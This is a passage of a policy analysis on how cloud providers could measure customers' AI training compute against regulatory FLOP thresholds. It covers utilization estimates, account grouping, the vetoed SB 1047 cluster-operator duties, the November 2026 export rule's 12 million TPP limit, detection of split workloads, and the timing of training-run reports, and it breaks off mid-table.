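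The voluntary design also means that officials might never test a model whose developer doesn't come forward. In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Lennett (2026) reports that the White House canceled the signing of a similar draft in May after objections from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others. That draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days of access. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the June order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, objected that the scheme wasn't really voluntary and that officials could use it to extend their control over AI. Sanders is right about the text, which imposes no duty on a developer that stays away. Whether Thierer is right depends on how officials use the order and whether companies feel free to refuse.

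### What a count of training operations leaves out

An operations trigger is the most practical of the three for finding large training runs, but Pistillo and colleagues describe several ways a model can become more capable without a larger run.

Much of a model's improvement can come after pre-training, from methods such as fine-tuning, better prompts and access to outside tools. These take far less compute than pre-training, yet many improve a model as much as using five times the training compute would, and some as much as using more than 20 times. A model pre-trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore perform like one pre-trained with 10^26. Pistillo and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold to leave a margin for this.

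Developers can also use more computing when the model is in use, by having it reason through intermediate steps or answer the same question many times and keeping the best result. This lets them get similar performance from a smaller training run, and a count that stops when training ends would not include that computing. Someone with many chips can run many copies of a model at once, which could make a cyberattack or disinformation campaign faster and larger without making the model any more capable.

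Specialized models create another gap. Biden's order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the order of amino acids in proteins. A provider can see how many operations a customer performs but not whether the data are biological. Even the developer might be unsure whether the lower threshold applies, because a general model could learn from every known protein sequence without its data being "primarily" biological.

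Better algorithms also weaken the measure over time. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an equally good language model halves about every 8.4 months. If that rate had held from October 2023, when Biden signed his order, to the end of 2026, a developer could match a 2023 run of 10^26 FLOP with about 4 × 10^24, or 23 times less. The estimate is very uncertain, though. Its range of 4.5 to 14.3 months implies a reduction of about 6 times to more than 300 times.

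### Updating the threshold

A fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways. Better algorithms let developers build capable models below it, which is a reason to lower it. Cheaper chips and growing budgets bring more developers above it, which is a reason to raise it. Only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and Pistillo and colleagues counted over 200 by the time they wrote. Egan and Heim add that better defenses against misuse could also justify a higher threshold, and they want government and industry to review it regularly.

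Commerce's plan to put the technical conditions in interpretive rules would have let it change the threshold without rewriting section 7.308. The AI Act lets the European Commission adjust its 10^25 FLOP threshold through secondary legislation and designate a model below the threshold that is equally capable. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models above 10^26 operations only if the computing also cost more than $100 million. The cost condition would have kept the law from covering smaller developers as computing became cheaper.

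Pistillo and colleagues also discuss ways to make US agencies act faster. Congress could let an agency put a new threshold into effect before taking public comments. It could also set a fixed interval for reviews, since a survey found that federal agencies with one were more likely to carry out reviews. Some researchers would rather define the threshold in "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A limit might then be 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency. But there is no agreed way to measure the adjustment, and a provider can't see which algorithms a customer uses, so a regulator would have to convert the threshold back into ordinary FLOP.

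If Commerce cut a threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, some customers might already have passed the new level. A provider that had kept usage totals could identify them the same day. A provider without totals would have to start counting from zero, and might miss a run that was nearly finished.

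## Measuring how much compute a customer has used

To know that a customer has crossed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a cloud provider needs a running total of that customer's compute use, and it has to start the total before anyone knows whether the customer will reach the threshold. The total depends on what type of chips the customer had, how many, for how long, and how heavily the customer used them. Providers usually know the first three well because customers pay for them. Most of the difficulty is in measuring the fourth.

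### Four terms and where they come from

The four terms of the FLOP formula (peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips) come from different records:

| Term | Usual source | If the customer rents bare machines |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP per second | The chip maker's data sheet | The provider knows the chip but may not know which number format the customer uses |
| Utilization | Hardware telemetry (readings from the chips), power readings or an assumed figure | The provider usually has no readings from inside the machines |
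| Active seconds | Job-scheduler accounting, or billed hours | Billed hours only |
| Number of chips | Cluster allocation records and billing | Known |

A job scheduler is software that assigns jobs to machines and logs when each job started and stopped and which chips it ran on. The provider can use these logs to exclude hours when the chips were idle. A customer that rents whole bare machines installs its own software and usually runs its own scheduler. The provider then knows that the customer had 25,000 chips around the clock, but has no log of the jobs.

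Heim and colleagues distinguish two ways to estimate a customer's compute use. A "theoretical" estimate multiplies the peak speed of the rented chips by the rental time and an assumed utilization. An "empirical" estimate replaces the assumption with measurements, such as each chip's operation count, the data moving in and out of its memory, or its power use.

Measured utilization can mislead too. Many monitoring tools report "GPU utilization" as the percentage of time that a graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual kind of AI chip, had any work at all. A chip can show 100% while performing only 40% of its peak FLOP, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. A provider that put the displayed figure into the formula would then overstate the customer's use by a factor of 2.5.

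### A worked example

Suppose a customer rents 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second when it calculates with 16-bit numbers, and the customer's training run achieves 40% of that. Together the chips perform:

25,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.40 = 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second

At that rate the customer reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 10.1 million seconds, or 117 days, and the provider bills it for 70 million chip-hours. If the provider sees only the bills and assumes full utilization, it will flag the customer near day 47, when the true total is about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

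The provider could assume a more realistic figure, but no single figure suits every customer. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, report that language model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of peak speed. Over that range, the same 25,000 chips cross the threshold on very different days:

| Utilization | Day the customer reaches 10^26 FLOP | Chip-hours |
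|---|---|---|
| 20% | 234 | 140 million |
| 40% | 117 | 70 million |
| 60% | 78 | 47 million |
| 100% | 47 | 28 million |

A provider that assumed 40% for everybody would flag all of these customers on day 117. That would be 39 days late for a customer that actually achieved 60% and 117 days early for one that achieved 20%.

The number format also affects the compute estimate. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a customer that trained in 8-bit at 40% of the higher peak would cross the threshold in about 58 days. The customer's code determines the format, which the provider may not know. When a chip uses several formats at once, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed for the shortest format and accepting that the estimate may be too high.

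Even a published example of this simple calculation can be wrong. Heim and colleagues wrote that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilization, to reach 10^26 operations. At the peak speed used here, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and about 38,000 chips would be enough to reach 10^26.

An advantage of assuming full utilization is that the estimate can't be too low. An H100 running at its peak 8-bit speed needs about 14 million hours to perform 10^26 FLOP, equivalent to about 1,600 chips running for a year. Any customer that has used fewer H100-hours than that can't have crossed the threshold, unless it trains with numbers shorter than 8 bits. A provider could therefore rule out nearly all its customers from billing records and measure utilization only for the few that remain.

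### What providers already record

Heim and colleagues interviewed staff at six cloud providers and read the privacy policies of large and small providers to find out what information they collect. They also considered whether a customer could falsify each kind.

| Information | Do providers collect it already? | Could a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
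| Chips requested and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, to keep the cluster running well | Partly, but probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, but probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Providers don't normally look |

The data most important for counting usage is the hardest for a customer to fake, but a customer can invent much of its identity information. A provider may therefore know exactly how many chip-hours an account has used but be wrong about who is behind it.

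Billing records are also an imperfect measure of use. Providers bill on-demand machines by the second or the hour, but customers who reserve machines for days or months pay whether or not they use them. No major provider publishes its exact procedure for allocating, measuring and billing use, so an outsider can't easily judge how two providers' totals compare.

On bare-metal machines, a provider can still measure power use and network traffic from outside. Power use isn't proportional to the number of operations, so the provider would have to calibrate its readings for each type of chip. Traffic shows which machines are working together, which helps the provider tell whether 25,000 chips are doing one job or a thousand small ones.

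Chips could supply better figures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 already has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory access and power, but they are meant for debugging and offer little protection against tampering. The paper cites an estimate that chips with secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become common enough to be useful. For now, a regulator has to rely on the providers' records.

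### Running totals and how long to keep them

A customer rarely uses the same number of chips from start to finish. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission tells AI developers to apply the formula separately to each period with a constant number of chips and then add the results. If the customer in the example used 10,000 chips for 30 days and then 25,000, it would use about 10^25 FLOP in the first period and reach a total of 10^26 on about day 135.

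A cloud provider could do the same sum each day and add the result to the customer's total. How long it has to keep the daily figures depends on what the law counts. If the law counts the compute used in a single run, a year is probably enough, since Erben and colleagues report that the largest runs usually take two to four months and are unlikely ever to take more than a year.

The provider should keep a rolling total of the last 12 months. If it reset the total every January 1, a customer could cross the threshold without anyone noticing. If the example run began on November 1, the customer would use about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of December and 4.8 × 10^25 in the new year, so neither year's total would reach 10^26. A rolling total would reach it in late February.

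A year is too short a time to keep usage totals if the law counts all the computing that went into a model, because a developer may come back to an old model and train it further. Erben and colleagues also describe a possible move toward continuous training, in which developers continually update a model and no run has a clear beginning or end. The provider would then have no obvious date for deleting the totals. Commerce's 2024 proposal doesn't help set one, because the records it covers don't include usage totals.

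Daily totals take almost no storage, so keeping them for years would cost little. Detailed telemetry takes much more. One reading per minute from each of 25,000 chips comes to about 4.2 billion readings over 117 days. Erben and colleagues think regulators should accept cluster-wide averages from developers instead of logs for every chip. A cloud provider could similarly delete the minute-by-minute readings after a few weeks and keep the daily averages, along with a note of any figures it had assumed.

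### Warning levels

In the example, a provider that measured use accurately would issue Egan and Heim's warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold on about days 58 and 94. A provider that assumed full utilization would issue them on days 23 and 37.

An unnecessary early warning of this kind only wastes some staff time on checking a customer, whereas an unnecessary report puts the customer's name in a government file. It therefore makes sense for a provider to base warnings on rough billing figures, then ask the customer for its utilization or take measurements before reporting anything.

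Warnings at a fixed percentage of the threshold give less notice as clusters grow. A customer with 200,000 H100s at 40% utilization would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than 15 days, and the 80% warning would come only three days beforehand. A provider could instead issue the warning when the customer is, say, 30 days from the threshold at its current speed. On a very large cluster, that warning would come on the first day.

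Heim and colleagues recommend recording the customer's speed for another reason. A developer might train part of a model with one provider and finish it with another. If the customer in the example left after 40 days, the first provider would have counted about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, too little to trigger even the 50% warning. But its records would show that the customer was using compute fast enough to pass 10^26 in under four months. Discovering that two accounts belong to the same customer is a separate problem.

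### Restarts and failed runs

In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a hardware failure occurs about every 30 minutes, according to Erben and colleagues. Developers therefore save a copy of the model at regular intervals. When a failure stops the run, they go back to the last copy and repeat the work done since.

The provider's total includes work repeated after failures, but this makes little difference. Meta had a chip failure about every three hours while it trained Llama 3, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that these failures reduced utilization by only about 1%.

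Failed runs matter much more. Suppose the developer in the example trains a model for 60 days, decides it isn't good enough, deletes it and starts again. On day 117 the provider's total reaches 10^26 FLOP, but the second run has used less than half of that. That run won't reach the threshold until day 177, and if the developer finishes the run before then, no single run will have crossed it.

Erben and colleagues recommend not counting the computing used for discarded experiments, and the European Commission excludes research that improves a model only through what the staff learned from it. But if a developer starts a training run from a copy of the model saved during an earlier run, some of the earlier run's computing went into the final model and should count. The provider would have to ask the customer whether this happened.

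The Commission's other rules also depend on details that a cloud provider can't see. A developer has to count the computing it used to generate private artificial training data, including examples it threw away. Developers don't have to count computing used to generate publicly available data or to run tests that only measure what a model can do. Erben and colleagues had argued for leaving out all reusable artificial data, despite the AI Act's wording.

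A developer can apply these rules because it knows what each job was for. Hardware measurements cover everything running on the chips, so a developer that wanted them to show only the computing that counts under the rules would need to run the rest on separate machines, which could slow training. Erben and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to exclude particular techniques. This is good advice for a law that relies on cloud providers, because they can apply a broad definition far more consistently than a precise one.

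### Telling training from other work

If the law covers only training, the provider needs a way to exclude customers who use their chips mainly for inference. Heim and colleagues call this workload classification.

They describe several signs of a very large training run, as of 2024. Such a run would use tens of thousands of chips with fast connections, keep them about equally busy throughout, produce regular patterns of traffic between them, and exchange little data with the internet. Inference usually looks different because the number of requests rises and falls during the day and the answers have to go back to users.

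These clues are becoming less reliable as training changes. Erben and colleagues note that some newer training methods rely heavily on inference-style computing, because the model generates many answers and learns from how good they are. A cluster doing this may look like it is serving the public.

The best-known accuracy figure is 95%, which researchers achieved with software that distinguishes AI workloads across ten model designs. They trained the software on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a collection of technical readings from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Heim and colleagues report similar results for other kinds of large-scale computing, including some from software that used only power readings.

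The researchers doubt that providers would do as well in practice. They ran most of the jobs themselves, on only a few types of hardware and probably with more standard software and data than real customers use. Nobody has systematically tested how well classification works against customers who try to disguise their training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Classification also becomes less accurate when a customer spreads training over several providers.

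Even 95% accuracy could produce many false reports. The provider described earlier has 5,000 small customers and one large developer. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of the small customers, the government would receive 250 false reports and probably one correct one. The provider can avoid this by first checking how many chips each customer has, since none of the small customers has enough to train a model near the threshold. It would then need to classify only the developer's work.

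Power use also gives a provider some indication of how large a workload is, but it is a poor guide to what the workload is for. BLOOM, an open language model that researchers trained in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. Running at their maximum rated power of 700 watts each, 25,000 H100s would use around 420,000 kilowatt-hours a day, more than a hundred times as much. However, a climate simulation or financial model on the same chips could use a similar amount, and no published study has measured how often power readings alone would lead a provider to mistake other work for AI training.

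Heim and colleagues suggest combining these methods. A provider would first list the types of cluster it rents out that are big enough to train a leading model, and collect readings from known jobs on each type. It would then ask every customer on such a cluster what it was doing, check the answer with the software, and investigate if the result contradicted the answer or was inconclusive. This is much better than reporting whatever the software flags, because it gives honest customers a chance to explain.

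A dishonest customer could change how its training job behaves to fool the software, but this would probably slow the job down. If disguising the example run made it 25% slower, the customer would need about 23 million extra chip-hours. That might deter a company that only wants to avoid paperwork, but probably not a government-backed group with a strong reason to hide.

### Compute provisioning audits

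*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes how a regulator could check these totals. The proposal is for a possible future rule that would let foreign cloud companies buy US chips only if they limited how much computing they sold to non-US customers. Under a "compute provisioning audit", each company would:

1. collect its allocation logs and its billing or usage records for each customer, plus telemetry if it has any;
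2. calculate each customer's FLOP with the formula, using a default utilization or power readings if it can't measure utilization;
3. add up each customer's jobs and compare the result with the chip-hours it billed;
4. send the totals and supporting records to the Bureau of Industry and Security, or to an approved auditor, twice a year.

The comparison in the third step is the most useful part. If the customer in the example paid for 70 million chip-hours but its logged jobs account for only 50 million, the company has to explain the other 20 million. The chips may have been idle, or the log may be missing some jobs. But when a customer rents bare machines, the company has no job logs to compare with the bills.

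Despite the name, the cloud company does all four steps itself. The paper says most of its methods require some trust in the companies concerned, since they supply the documents and could falsify them. It rates the audit's effectiveness as "medium", meaning it gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade it. This rating is based on judgment rather than testing. The paper also calls the audit "relatively invasive" and suggests limiting it to heavy users in high-risk countries. Cloud companies would probably also need to share information with each other, so that a customer couldn't stay under the limit by splitting its work among them.

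These audits would produce periodic reports on large users instead of a report each time somebody crosses a threshold. Officials would have to add up totals from different periods, because a run that continued past June 30 would appear as two smaller amounts.

### Checking the total against the developer's own figure

A developer can also estimate a run's size without looking at the chips. For most language models, the total number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP this way, about 6% less than a more detailed calculation gives.

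This estimate covers one training run and leaves out failed experiments and inference, so it would help a regulator interpret a cloud provider's larger total. But only the developer has the information needed to make it, and may regard the parameter count and amount of data as trade secrets. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage developers to voluntarily request usage data from their cloud providers as evidence for their own figures.

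The two methods won't match exactly. Erben and colleagues cite research in which the results usually agreed to within a factor of two, and they would treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. The European Commission is stricter about single estimates, letting developers use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% if they document their assumptions. A cloud provider that assumed 40% utilization for everyone could not meet that standard, because its figure would be twice the true amount for a customer that achieved 20% and a third too low for one that achieved 60%.

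Small disagreements matter most near the reporting threshold. If a developer estimates its run at 7 × 10^25 FLOP and its cloud provider counts 1.2 × 10^26, both could be honest and competent, but only the provider's count would require a report.

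## The customer records a threshold duty still needs

A compute threshold applies to companies, but billing systems count chip-hours by account, so a provider can't add up a company's use until it knows which accounts belong to that company. If a customer has a single account, the provider can count its chip-hours and find out who it is only when the total gets close to the threshold. Event reports are attractive because this approach would spare almost every customer an identity check.

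### Deciding which accounts are one customer

Suppose the 25,000 H100s in the earlier example serve one AI developer with three accounts, and the law counts all the compute a customer uses. The developer's research team rents 10,000 chips, an Irish subsidiary rents 9,000, and a startup the developer bought last year still rents 6,000 under its old contract. Together the accounts reach 10^26 FLOP on day 117, when the largest has used only 4 × 10^25, too little even for a warning at 50% of the threshold. The provider therefore does not report the developer, even though no one has hidden anything.

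Some links between accounts are easy to find, such as a shared payment card or email domain. The startup probably shares neither with its new parent. To count it correctly, the provider has to learn that it was sold and who owns it now, even though the account opened long before the sale.

A law also has to say how closely connected two companies must be to count as one customer. Suppose two developers each own half of a joint venture that uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and each has also used 5 × 10^25 on its own. If the law counts a joint venture's use toward every company that owns at least 25% of it, each developer's total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the provider reports both. If the law counts only majority-owned companies, the provider reports neither.

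Resellers cause both false positives and false negatives. A reseller that rents 25,000 chips and sublets them to 400 small companies will cross the threshold although none of its customers trains a large model. A developer that rents through resellers may not appear in the original provider's records. Resellers therefore have to either count their own customers' use or tell the provider who the large users are.

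### The cluster-operator duty in SB 1047

California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 was close to a pure threshold design for customer identification. Besides its rules for AI developers, it placed duties on anyone operating a "computing cluster" with a top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, the same level as in President Biden's 2023 order. The operator needed written procedures for any customer that used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. For those customers, it would have had to:

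- obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, means and source of payment, and the email address and telephone contact used to verify the identity;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- validate the information and repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale;
- retain the IP addresses from which the customer reached or managed the service, with dates and times;
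- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models.

SB 1047 would have required operators to keep records of what they did under these rules for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have required records to be kept for two years after an account closed. SB 1047 did not require operators to notify anyone when a customer crossed the threshold, so the threshold determined whose information they collected, and the state would have seen that information only by asking. Operators could have let a corporate customer give company contact details instead of an individual's, which would have limited the personal data they held.

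Under SB 1047, a large operator with 5,000 small customers and one AI developer would have had to identify only the developer, though it would still have needed a usage total for every customer. A threshold can therefore replace thousands of identity files with one when each customer has a single account.

The bill did much less to help operators recognize a customer with several accounts. It required operators to obtain the customer's identity but not to ask who owned it, and it did not say when related companies counted as one customer. In the three-account example, no single account would have used enough compute to trigger the duty, though an operator could have chosen to group the accounts.

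The threshold would also have been awkward for an operator to apply, because the bill's $100 million cost condition rested on the developer's reasonable assessment of average cloud prices when training began, not on the operator's own prices. The run in the example takes 70 million chip-hours, so it would cost $100 million at about $1.43 per chip-hour. If the average price were lower, the customer could pass 10^26 without training a covered model.

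Like other capacity triggers, the cluster definition would have missed large runs on slower clusters. The provider in the example has only 25,000 H100s, so it would have had no duties as a cluster operator.

### Twelve million TPP

Commerce's November 2026 export rule also sets a compute threshold, but it counts only computing that goes to covered companies, meaning those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo. Under the new section 744.24, a company needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows the data center gives or will give covered companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP".

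Total processing performance (TPP) is the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power. It multiplies the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it calculates with. An H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so its TPP is about 15,800 in both formats. TPP therefore avoids the uncertainty over number formats that affects FLOP counts.

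Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of a group of chips. According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s are enough to exceed the 12 million limit. This limit is low compared with the thresholds for training runs. At 40% utilization, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The limit is also based on capacity, so it applies regardless of how long or how heavily customers use the chips.

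WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) compares the limit with the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export rule that the November rule formally repeals. The older rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a license under an exception for small orders. The new limit applies anywhere outside the United States, but it doesn't cover data centers inside the country because their chips haven't been exported.

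### Why a limit on some customers means checking nearly all of them

To show that covered companies have access to no more than 12 million TPP, a data center operator has to know which of its customers are covered, and it can't tell from their size. Suppose an operator in Norway has 10,000 H100s and rents 25 to each of 400 customers. It has checked the owners of 369 customers and found none with ties to a listed country. The other 31 rent 775 chips in total, which is over the limit, so the operator can't rule out a violation. It would have to check at least one more customer, and check new customers as they arrived.

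That calculation assumes that the rule adds together the computing of unrelated covered companies. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule doesn't clearly settle this. If each covered company has its own limit, a customer with 25 chips could matter only if it shares a parent with many others, and the operator could concentrate its record-keeping on large customers and corporate groups. If the limit applies to all covered companies together, the operator needs records on almost every customer.

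The rule's due-diligence note points toward general screening on either reading. Under the note, chip sellers should obtain information about the data center's know-your-customer checks and be able to provide it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the note as covering whether "any data center customers are subject to direct or indirect ownership or control" by people or companies in the listed places. That wording has no exemption for small customers. Holland & Knight reads it as extending the idea of an ultimate parent to control as well as ownership, so a company with a minority Chinese investor that can direct its decisions might count.

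An operator can avoid most of this work only if it has very few chips. A site with fewer than 758 H100s and no links to other sites can't cross the limit, whoever its customers are.

Under the rule, a seller also faces what export lawyers call a red flag if a data center can't or won't provide enough information. The seller must resolve this warning sign before going ahead, and until it does, the rule presumes that it knows of a prohibited use. The seller therefore can't defend itself by pointing out that the data center had no evidence of Chinese customers.

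This is stricter than the "knowledge" standard in Commerce's 2024 proposal, which let officials infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoided the facts. Under the November rule, an honest operator that has never asked its customers who owns them puts its chip supplier in the same position as an operator that refuses to answer. In practice, a data center that wants more American chips has to keep an ownership record on most of its customers, although the rule does not require it to send the government a list of them.

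### Customers of customers, and linked sites

Ownership records don't show whom a customer works for, which can also bring it under the rule. The rule's introduction extends the limit to computing for an allowed customer that trains AI models for a covered company, takes part in the training, or provides models to one. A French company with only French owners could fall under the rule because it trains a model for a Chinese manufacturer. The operator would have to ask each customer whom it works for, and probably how much of its computing that work uses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centers to need new contract terms with their customers, and some customers to need new terms with their own customers.

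The limit applies to "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link them. If covered companies use 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, the combined 800 exceed the limit, even though each site is far below it. An operator therefore needs each customer's total across its network as well as at each building.

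The operator also has to keep its customer records current. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer, even if the chips stay in the same racks with the same owner. If a Chinese company buys one of the Norwegian operator's customers, the operator's total for covered companies rises even if no one rents another chip. A second article in the National Law Review (2026) notes that sellers shipping without a license must warn buyers that a change to a prohibited use needs authorization.

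Under the one exclusion based on use, a data center can provide more than 12 million TPP to covered companies if they use the chips exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users, and if the exporter reports the arrangement. The exclusion doesn't cover systems that generate new content. A company relying on it needs evidence of what the customer runs, which ordinary billing records don't contain.

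### Dates, gaps and the dispute over authority

Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have 30 days to arrive. The Bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, but companies have to comply in the meantime. Data centers that already provided a "significant volume" of computing to covered companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. A pending application isn't enough.

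The rule doesn't define "significant volume", though WilmerHale thinks the Bureau probably means the same 12 million TPP. It is also unclear what the license would authorize, because the main prohibition concerns sending or transferring chips, and an operator that has served the same Chinese customer since 2025 may be doing neither. The Bureau warns in the rule that operators without a license could face future export restrictions, which suggests that its main leverage is their need for more chips.

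The Bureau's authority to regulate remote access is in dispute. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau advised in 2009 that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. It reasoned that a customer who only uses a distant machine receives no goods, software or technology. The Bureau also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the export-control statute to technology that foreign adversaries use through the cloud, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale points out that the Bureau has now acted without the legal change it had apparently thought necessary.

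The Bureau of Industry and Security's best answer is that the new license requirement applies to chips. Export rules have long restricted what buyers may do with sensitive goods, and the Bureau describes the rule as aligning remote access with existing controls on physical shipments. This is persuasive for new sales, where a chip crosses a border. It is harder to accept for chips already in place, because only who logs in changes, and calling that a "transfer" comes close to licensing the cloud service itself. A court could reject the requirement for installed chips and still leave sellers with the duty to collect evidence of customer checks.

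The Bureau also says that a 2023 control on sending chips "for an entity" in a listed country always applied when such an entity remotely used more than half of a data center's computing. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's assertions about earlier deployments contestable, and the 2009 advice gives companies good reason to say they were following the Bureau's own reading.

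This older test also requires a different total. In a data center with 1,000 H100s, a covered company using 501 would pass 50% but stay well below 12 million TPP. An operator has to know each covered company's share of the site as well as the combined amount.

### Detecting divided workloads

Some customers may split their use across several accounts or providers to stay below a threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026) call this "compute structuring", after the banking term for splitting up cash transactions to avoid reports. Their paper, *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, proposes a two-stage method for detecting it.

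The provider's software first sorts individual jobs. It classifies a job as training if the customer says it is. For any other job, it compares the total number of operations, the speed and the traffic between machines with cutoffs. A job over all three cutoffs counts as training, and a job over only one or two counts as "potentially training". Seferis and Fist suggest a cutoff of 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 in President Biden's 2023 order, because several smaller jobs might belong to one run.

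In the second stage, the software combines a customer's possible training jobs if they follow one another, or if they run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If a combination exceeds the legal threshold, or is fast enough to train a leading model within about three to four years, the software flags the customer for inspection.

The speed test would flag many customers that never come near the threshold. Performing 10^26 operations in three years takes about 2,700 H100s at 40% utilization, and far more companies can rent that many chips than train frontier models. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect that only a few companies could afford such training. But their low cutoffs would expose many more companies than that to inspection.

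Seferis and Fist argue for the method step by step but don't test it on real or simulated workloads. Part of their reasoning is strong, because adding fake activity to disguise a training job doesn't reduce the operations the training needs, so a large job remains large. They say the method could fail in one case, when training is spread over distant sites that hardly communicate. The experiments they cite, from 2023 and 2024, had managed this only with small models.

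The method depends on three kinds of records:

- **Workload data.** Providers need the chips and time requested for each job, the traffic between machines and the data entering and leaving the cluster. Most providers already collect these.
- **Customer identity.** The software starts with a customer identifier and gathers the jobs that belong to it.
- **Pooled reports.** Providers have to share information on large jobs with each other or a central regulator, using customer identifiers in place of legal names.

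Seferis and Fist regard pooling as the main obstacle, since the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate. Verifying customers' identities may be just as difficult. In 2023, Egan and Heim found no US rule requiring cloud providers to do this, although Seferis and Fist write that providers are already required to. Commerce's proposal to create such a rule is dormant, and customers can falsify much of what providers do collect.

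The method can connect ten jobs under one identifier, but it has no step for discovering that two identifiers belong to the same company. The three-account developer would look like three customers unless somebody had already checked who owned the startup and the subsidiary. Replacing names with identifiers protects privacy, but the identifiers help to add up use across providers only if every provider gives the same company the same identifier, which requires somebody to know which company is behind each one.

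### The minimum record set

A threshold duty can work without full identity files on small customers if the provider starts checking customers well before they reach the threshold. Seferis and Fist's cutoff of 10^24 operations is a reasonable place to start if the provider applies it to a customer's yearly total. At 40% utilization, a customer would need about 80 H100s running all year to reach it. In the earlier example, each of the 5,000 small customers used less than a tenth of the cutoff, so the provider would check only the developer.

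| Record | Which customers | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Account, payment source, chips and hours used | All | Keeping totals and spotting accounts with the same payer |
| Verified legal name, ultimate parent and anyone else in control | Those above the lower cutoff | Adding up the use of related companies |
| Whether the customer resells computing or trains models for others, and for whom | Those above the lower cutoff | Assigning the use to the right company |
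| An identifier that all providers use for the same company | Those above the lower cutoff | Adding up use at different providers |
| Measured utilization and the purpose of the computing | Those approaching the threshold | Deciding whether a report is due |

This identity file is smaller than the one Commerce proposed in 2024. It leaves out telephone numbers and login histories, which help investigators trace hackers but aren't needed to count FLOP, and it adds usage totals. SB 1047 would have covered most of the last row and part of the first two, but not the information on owners.

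A lower cutoff works only when the threshold applies to each company separately. Under a limit like the one in section 744.24, which may combine the compute use of many unrelated companies, the operator needs ownership records for nearly every customer.

The provider should keep ownership records for at least as long as the usage totals based on them, and update them when a customer's ownership changes. If a developer that has used 6 × 10^25 FLOP in the past year buys a company that has used 5 × 10^25, their combined total passes 10^26 on the day of the sale.

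## Reporting before, during or after a training run

A developer or cloud provider can report a training run while the developer is still planning it, when the run crosses a compute threshold, or once the model is finished. Officials have the most time to respond to an early report, but it describes a model that doesn't exist yet. A report on a finished model can include test results, but by then the developer has paid for the run and has a model that somebody could steal.

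At 40% utilization, the 25,000 H100s in the earlier example pass 10^26 FLOP on day 117. Suppose the run starts on March 1, 2027, and ends on August 23 (day 176), having used about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Depending on the law, the government could first hear of it more than four months before the start or two months after the end.

### What a developer knows, and when

Outsiders know little about how companies schedule their training runs. Erben and colleagues reason that a company about to spend this much money has to plan carefully, and they estimate what it knows at each stage. The first three columns below follow their estimates, and the last lists what officials could do with a report at each stage.

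| Stage | Usual timing | What the developer knows | What officials could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning infrastructure | 3 to 12 months before training | Rough size of the model, most computing it could use | Raise concerns before the developer commits most of the money |
| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months before | Design, approximate parameter count, amount of data | Ask about security plans |
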